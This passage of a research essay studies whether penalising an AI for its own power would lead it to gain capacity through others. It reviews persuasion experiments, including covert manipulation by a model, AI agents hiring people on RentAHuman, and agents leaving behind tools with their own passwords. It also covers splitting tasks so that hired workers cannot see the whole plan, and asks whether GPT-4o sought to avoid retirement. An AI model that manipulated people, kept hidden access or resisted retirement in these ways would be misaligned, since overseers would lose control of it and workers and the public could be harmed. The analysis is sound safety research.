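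The changes in opinion also faded over time. In related experiments on British policy questions, the same team found that a conversation with an AI shifted opinions by 12.9 percentage points immediately afterward and 1.9 points five to ten months later. The effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to an undetectable 0.4. An earlier UK experiment, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that 36 to 42% of the effect remained after one month. The studies used different models and questions, but they suggest that much of the effect disappears within weeks and most of the rest within a year.

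A short-lived effect can still be enough if the person makes one lasting decision. A manager who signs a two-year contract with a cleaning firm is still bound by it after her enthusiasm fades, and flawed code can stay in use after a reviewer approves it once. The follow-ups measured whether people still held an opinion or would donate again, so they provide little evidence about capacity that an AI could place in a contract or a program through a single approval. An AI that works with someone every day could also renew its influence, although Kalla's eight weeks of covert arguments had very little effect.

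*Persuasion Propagation* (2026) found that persuading an AI agent in one interaction could change how it behaved in a later, unrelated task, even when the final output looked normal. But a change in behavior is not the same as a lasting willingness to help, which an AI would need in order to call on the agent for another goal.

### Ability under instruction and motive

In every experiment designed to measure persuasion, researchers gave the model its goal. The results show what the models could do, which is only part of the argument about penalties. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was among the best at redirecting another agent's research but refused nearly every instruction to coerce, so a model's ability can differ widely from its willingness. It might also behave differently in real use, because Smith and colleagues did not control for whether models recognized they were being tested.

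None of the experiments penalized a model for its own power. To test whether such a penalty leads a model to work through others, researchers would have to train two copies on the same task, penalize only one for gaining access or permissions, and give both the chance to enlist a colleague. If both enlisted her equally often, it would probably be because her help was useful. If the penalized copy enlisted her more often, the penalty would be a plausible cause. A later request could show whether she was still willing to help.

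Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, studied Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. In conversations about public policy, 30.3% of the model's responses contained a manipulative element, such as an appeal to guilt, when the researchers told it to use such methods. The figure was 8.8% when they gave it only a covert goal and told it not to deceive anyone. The model therefore used some manipulative methods without being told to, though the researchers had chosen its goal.

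In those conversations, both versions did better than information cards at changing beliefs and getting people to agree to sign a petition, but the extra manipulation made no significant difference. Counting manipulative messages would therefore be a poor way to estimate how much help an AI had gained.

Language models often use persuasion without being assigned a goal, but this is weak evidence of a motive. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) examined five models in everyday conversations and found persuasive techniques in nearly all of the conversations. Much of this persuasion consisted of giving reasons and figures, which a model might do by default when it answers a question.

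Training can strengthen such habits. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) compared two ways of giving a model particular personality traits. Further training on examples reliably made the model persuade people without being asked, but adjusting its internal activations did not. Training on persuasion about harmless topics also made a model more likely to persuade people on harmful ones.

An own-power penalty could conceivably create a similar habit. If a model earned more reward whenever it got a colleague to use her permissions instead of requesting its own, training might strengthen that behavior without the model calculating its measured power. The model might then keep doing this on tasks where no penalty applied.

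## Records of AI agents using people and software

AI agents already hire people and use software written by others. Their behavior can show how easily an agent gets outside help, and whether a penalty on an agent's own power would count that kind of help. Nobody is known to have trained these agents with such a penalty, so their behavior can't show what it would cause.

The best records come from RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026 to let AI agents pay people to run errands. An agent can search profiles by skill, place and price, post an offer, and release the payment when it has proof of the work. Semafor reported that month that an agent helping to run a convention detected that the beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more.

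### Who posted the offers

For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) downloaded all 303 offers that the site showed publicly on February 20, 2026. The offers had been posted over about two weeks, more than half of them in the first five days, so they may reflect people trying out a new website more than its ordinary use.

Each poster's account number has a prefix that depends on how the poster connects to the site. From these prefixes, Mehta and Deshkumar worked out that 204 offers came through a web browser. Another 52 came through API keys, which let a program post directly, and the remaining 47 came through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI agents to outside software. These two programmatic channels together accounted for 99 offers, or about 33%.

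They call this a lower bound because a program can also operate a browser. It is a lower bound on automated posting, but not on how many offers an AI decided to make, because a person can write an offer and send it with an API key, or tell an agent exactly what to post.

The timing of the offers is some further evidence of automation. The median gap between consecutive posts was 4 minutes in the programmatic channels and about 34 minutes in the browser channel. One account posted 20 offers with a median gap of 28 seconds, using three names, one of them "Claude". A system called GroundAssist posted seven offers asking workers to phone a public library and send what they learned to a web address, apparently for a program to read.

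Some of the automated offers gave 127.0.0.1 as the address for results. That address always refers to the computer that opens it, so a worker who used it would have sent the answer to their own machine. Mehta and Deshkumar take the address as a sign of a closed loop in which software posts the job and reads the answer, but it is better evidence that software wrote the offer than that the loop worked.

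The site also labels each poster by type. The label was "human" on 300 of the 303 offers, including, by Mehta and Deshkumar's count, all 99 programmatic offers. Workers therefore had no reliable way to tell whether a person, an AI agent or an ordinary script was employing them. Account names didn't help much either, since they could be changed at any time.

*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 paid tasks visible on May 31, all but one of them on RentAHuman. The poster was labeled "human" for 676 tasks, an agent or bot for 72, and "other" for 31. The 72 tasks came from only 20 displayed names. They made up 9% of the total, compared with 33% in February, but the two figures don't establish that automated posting fell, because the February figure is based on the posting channel and the May figure on unverified labels.

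Tasks labeled "agent" or "bot" required physical work more often than those labeled "human" (75% compared with 45%). This is consistent with agents hiring people mainly for what software can't do. But YeckehZaare could not confirm any single difference between the two groups, partly because a few posters could account for much of it.

Even a listing that mentions an AI may have a person behind it. In February, an account called "Clawdia" asked someone to bring a cold drink to a man at a club in Barcelona at exactly 19:30. Mehta and Deshkumar describe this as an agent arranging a physical delivery with no apparent human review. But Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, quotes more of the offer, in which the agent calls the man "my human David", so the agent may have been passing on what its user wanted.

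*Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) reports that in October someone in Budapest earned $70 for standing in a square for two hours with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job." A Hungarian artist had placed the offer to try out the site that listed it. The site's founder, Alexander Liteplo, told Pérez Colomé that people who run or use agents post most of the listings.

Some offers sought help with things like fraudulent accounts, impersonation and fake social media engagement. Mehta and Deshkumar tested seven simple filters on the 303 offers and flagged 52. They judged only one of the 52 harmless, although their breakdown by type of misuse adds up to 35. Either way, the site could have caught many of the worst offers with basic checks. The offers came from both people's browsers and programmatic channels, so they aren't evidence that AI agents chose to commit fraud.

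### Sign-ups and finished jobs

RentAHuman reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks of opening. By July it reported more than 776,000, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a commentary by an Iranian lawyer who had signed up out of curiosity. The site's undated homepage, *Hire humans for any task*, reports more than 787,000 profiles but gives no count of finished jobs.

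*At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026) reports that the site had more than 590,000 registered workers on March 11. Its co-founder Patricia Tani said they had completed more than 5,500 jobs, or about one for every 107 people registered.

The number of available jobs is also easy to misread. In February, the homepage advertised 12,049 "total bounties", which is exactly the number of places for workers in the 303 offers that Mehta and Deshkumar collected. One offer could have hundreds of places, such as one that asked 500 people to follow a social media account. Reported figures of more than 11,000 job ads around that time probably also refer to places rather than offers.

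Few of those places had been filled. Mehta and Deshkumar give conflicting figures, but the rate was between 0.8% and 2.4%. Of the 37 offers marked as completed, 35 had no filled places. One of the researchers applied for a job following an Instagram page, did it and sent a screenshot. The poster never accepted the application or paid, so a finished job may not appear in the records as finished.

These numbers are low because too few posters followed through, not because willing workers were scarce. The median offer attracted 29 applications. A reporter for *Wired*, whose experience Becher describes, couldn't get hired even after lowering his rate to $5 an hour. Attainable utility measures the help an agent could get, so the number of applicants is a better guide to it than the number of finished jobs, though an application doesn't guarantee that someone will do the work well.

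An agent can buy most of this capacity on request. As with the freelancer who works for money, a well-informed penalty would count it mainly when the agent got its budget and access to the site, not at each errand. The penalty would also have to use a realistic estimate of how many people would accept and do the work, which is far lower than the number of registered profiles.

One offer paid $90 for a 3D design of a robot's outer shell, complete with camera holes and screw positions, and included the sentence "I need a body." Mehta and Deshkumar think the agent probably wrote the offer on its own, given the technical detail and how fast the account posted, but a person could have told it to write that way as a joke. Either way, whoever received the design could have kept using it after the worker was paid. The same is true of much of the software that agents use and help write.

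### From reading to acting

An AI agent can do little outside its own conversation without tools, which are functions that let it do things like search a database, send an email or click on a web page. In *How are AI agents used?*, Merlin Stein (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute surveyed 177,436 tools published between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein collected them mainly from the code-sharing site GitHub and from Smithery, a registry of tools for agents. The tools came from 19,388 MCP servers, which are programs that each make one or more tools available to agents. Stein began with 73,338 candidate servers and used a language model to remove those that were not real servers.

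The same model sorted the tools into three types: perception tools read information, reasoning tools analyze it, and action tools change something outside the agent. People with advanced degrees in machine learning checked a sample of these labels and agreed with them 81% of the time.

Over the 16 months, action tools went from 27% of downloads to 65%. Much of the change came from tools that let an agent control a web browser or a whole computer. Because these tools are useful for a very wide range of goals, one of them would raise an agent's measured power considerably more than a tool that looks up train times. The number of servers that let agents make payments also grew, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. An agent with one of these servers and an account on a site like RentAHuman can pay someone to do work without asking its user to handle the payment.

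The shift is more in what people download than in what they build. Only 36% of the published tools were action tools, while 51% were for perception. Stein had download figures for about a fifth of the servers and counted each download as one use of every tool on that server, so a developer who installed a server to read files would also count as a user of its tool for deleting them. The figures are decent evidence that developers want agents that can act, but they don't show whether or how often agents used the tools, and they leave out private tools and many that run on remote computers.

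AI also helps to write these tools. Stein looked for signs such as an AI listed as a co-author of the code, or a settings file for a coding agent. The share of new servers with such signs in their first month rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026, and was 28% over the whole period. Stein believes this underestimates AI's contribution, because much AI-written code carries no label. But part of the rise could come from coding agents labeling their work more often. A single sign was enough for a server to count, so the 62% includes servers where AI wrote nearly all the code and others where it may have fixed only a few lines.

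None of this shows that an agent decided to expand its own abilities. When a developer asks a coding agent for a calendar tool, AI writes the tool, but the idea is the developer's. Similarly, Becher reports that Liteplo, a software engineer, "vibe-coded" RentAHuman in a day and a half. Vibe-coding usually means that AI writes most of the code from plain-language instructions. AI helped create lasting capacity for other people's agents, which can now use that code to hire workers, but it did so because Liteplo wanted the website.

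### Tools that outlast their task

Suppose an AI has to rename 400 invoices. It writes a short script, runs it once and deletes it. The invoices keep their new names, but nobody can do anything they couldn't do before. The AI could write the same script again in a few seconds, so deleting it hardly affects the AI's measured power.

If the AI instead leaves the script on the company's server and sets it to rename new invoices every night, the company gains an ability that it keeps even if someone switches the AI off. But if the invoice format changes and nobody remembers that the script exists, it will keep making mistakes.

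How much such a tool adds to the AI's own power depends on who can call it and which permissions it keeps. Suppose the AI may use a customer database for one day, and an auxiliary goal is worth 10 to the AI with access to the database and 2 without it. If the AI only runs a script, the goal is worth 2 again the next morning. If it leaves behind a tool that has its own password and will answer the AI's requests, the goal is still worth 10. An own-power penalty would include that increase of 8 if it compared the two futures after the day ended, but not if it compared them only while the AI still had access, when the goal is worth 10 in both.

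If the tool only sends the sales team a report every morning, the penalty is zero, as with the stock macro, even though the tool keeps its access to the database. This is harmless if the company wanted the report. If the report mainly serves the AI's own project, the company is running a program for that project with a password whose use nobody is checking.

Stein's survey can't show how common such tools are. It covers only published tools, so it misses scripts that an agent writes and deletes or leaves running on a private server. Stein expects that if agents learn to make reliable tools whenever they need them, fewer may be published and counting public ones will stop being useful. To find the tools that agents leave behind, a company would need its own record of which agent created each program, which passwords the program holds, when it last ran and who can turn it off.

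### Who answers for a hired worker

In Porto, someone accepted €9 to walk slowly in circles in front of the city hall for ten minutes and record a video. The listing gave no reason, and Pérez Colomé calls its purpose unclear. The errand was probably harmless, but the worker had no way to check. If such an errand turned out to be part of a crime, it would be hard to say who was responsible.

Under UK law, someone who helps or encourages a crime can be convicted as if they had committed it themselves. Krook explains that this requires an intention to help. An AI agent doesn't meet the requirement, because the law treats it as software or property, not as something with a mind that could be guilty. The liability of a worker hired by an AI agent probably depends on what the worker knew. Under the innocent agent principle, a person who unknowingly carries out part of someone else's crime generally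 isn't guilty of it, and liability falls instead on whoever used that person. If an AI did the hiring, there may be nobody in that position whom a court can convict.

This doesn't protect a user who deliberately tells an agent to commit a crime. That user has the required intention, although the instruction may be hard to trace through several agents and workers. Krook considers two harder cases. In one, the user gives the agent a lawful goal and the agent exceeds its instructions. In the other, nobody knows who the user is or what they intended. The developer may not have been able to predict the agent's behavior either. Krook calls it a "responsibility gap" when harm occurs in cases like these and nobody clearly answers for it.

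The position is simpler when the person knows what they are doing. Krook describes the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a chatbot in 2021 that he planned to kill the Queen. The chatbot encouraged him, and police later arrested him on palace grounds with a crossbow. The judge found that the chatbot's words were part of the reason he acted, but did not decide whether the chatbot was to blame. Only Chail was convicted, though a human friend who had said the same things could probably have been convicted too.

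Dividing the work makes it less likely that any worker will know enough. In an example from JURIST's commentary, an agent that has to find out someone's daily routine could split the job into small observations and give each one to a different worker. None of the workers would learn what the others had been asked to do, so only the agent and the person who instructed it could see the whole job.

The same commentary discusses who the other party to the contract is when an agent hires someone. It could be the developer who built the agent, the company that owns the account, or the website. The researcher who followed the Instagram page and never got paid would have had to work out which one it was before suing.

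Krook suggests making users and workers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, so a court could hold them responsible without proving intent. Krook would also make it an offense to knowingly bypass an AI's safeguards, and would hold developers liable for harm to the public and for systemic risks. Krook considers holding AI agents themselves responsible but finds this impractical.

Strict liability would give workers a reason to refuse jobs like the one in Porto, but workers see the least of the plan. On RentAHuman, even the label meant to show them who was hiring was "human" almost every time. It would be fairer to start with the person who gives the agent money and an account, since that person can set a budget, restrict what the agent may request and read its messages. Mehta and Deshkumar propose that websites show workers how each offer was posted and require a person to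 approve risky ones. Approval would also help a court, because someone would have seen the request before a worker acted on it.

A worker's ignorance also matters for the own-power penalty. Someone who would refuse to help with a plan may agree to a harmless-looking piece of it, so an agent that can hide its purpose can get help with more goals. The penalty could count that extra power if the agent correctly predicted how people would respond. But neither the penalty nor the formal measures that divide credit among agents can determine who should compensate a victim, because that depends on what people knew and what they had a duty to check.

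### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

People sometimes act in a model's favor without payment or a contract. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, a model many users had grown attached to, from its chatbot ChatGPT. Users protested, many under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the model back for paying subscribers. In January 2026, the company announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Users campaigned again, but OpenAI retired the model as planned.

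GPT-4o contributed to the campaign through the way it had talked to people. OpenAI said users had told it that they preferred the model's conversational style and warmth, and that some needed more time to move their work to another model. These reasons explain the protests without assuming that GPT-4o wanted to stay available or asked anyone for help.

A protest letter that GPT-4o wrote at a user's request would be weak evidence of such a wish, because the model writes letters on request about many subjects. Conversations in which the model raised its retirement unprompted and urged people to oppose it would be much stronger evidence, especially if those people had not already planned to protest. OpenAI's explanation mentions no such conversations. The campaign shows that users were attached to the model, but it doesn't establish that the model tried to recruit them.

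A user who wants to keep GPT-4o may help it stay available and do nothing else for it, like the office manager who is convinced only of the AI's project. A campaign by such users would therefore barely raise a penalty based on random auxiliary goals. It could raise a penalty based on survival, since the protests in 2025 kept the model in ChatGPT for about six more months.

Even then, the penalty would have to link the campaign to thousands of ordinary conversations. One friendly reply has almost no effect on whether a company keeps a model, so the penalty for it would be close to zero. The effect comes from repeating the same manner with a very large number of people. Training can produce that manner simply because users rate warm answers highly, without the model predicting that anyone will defend it.
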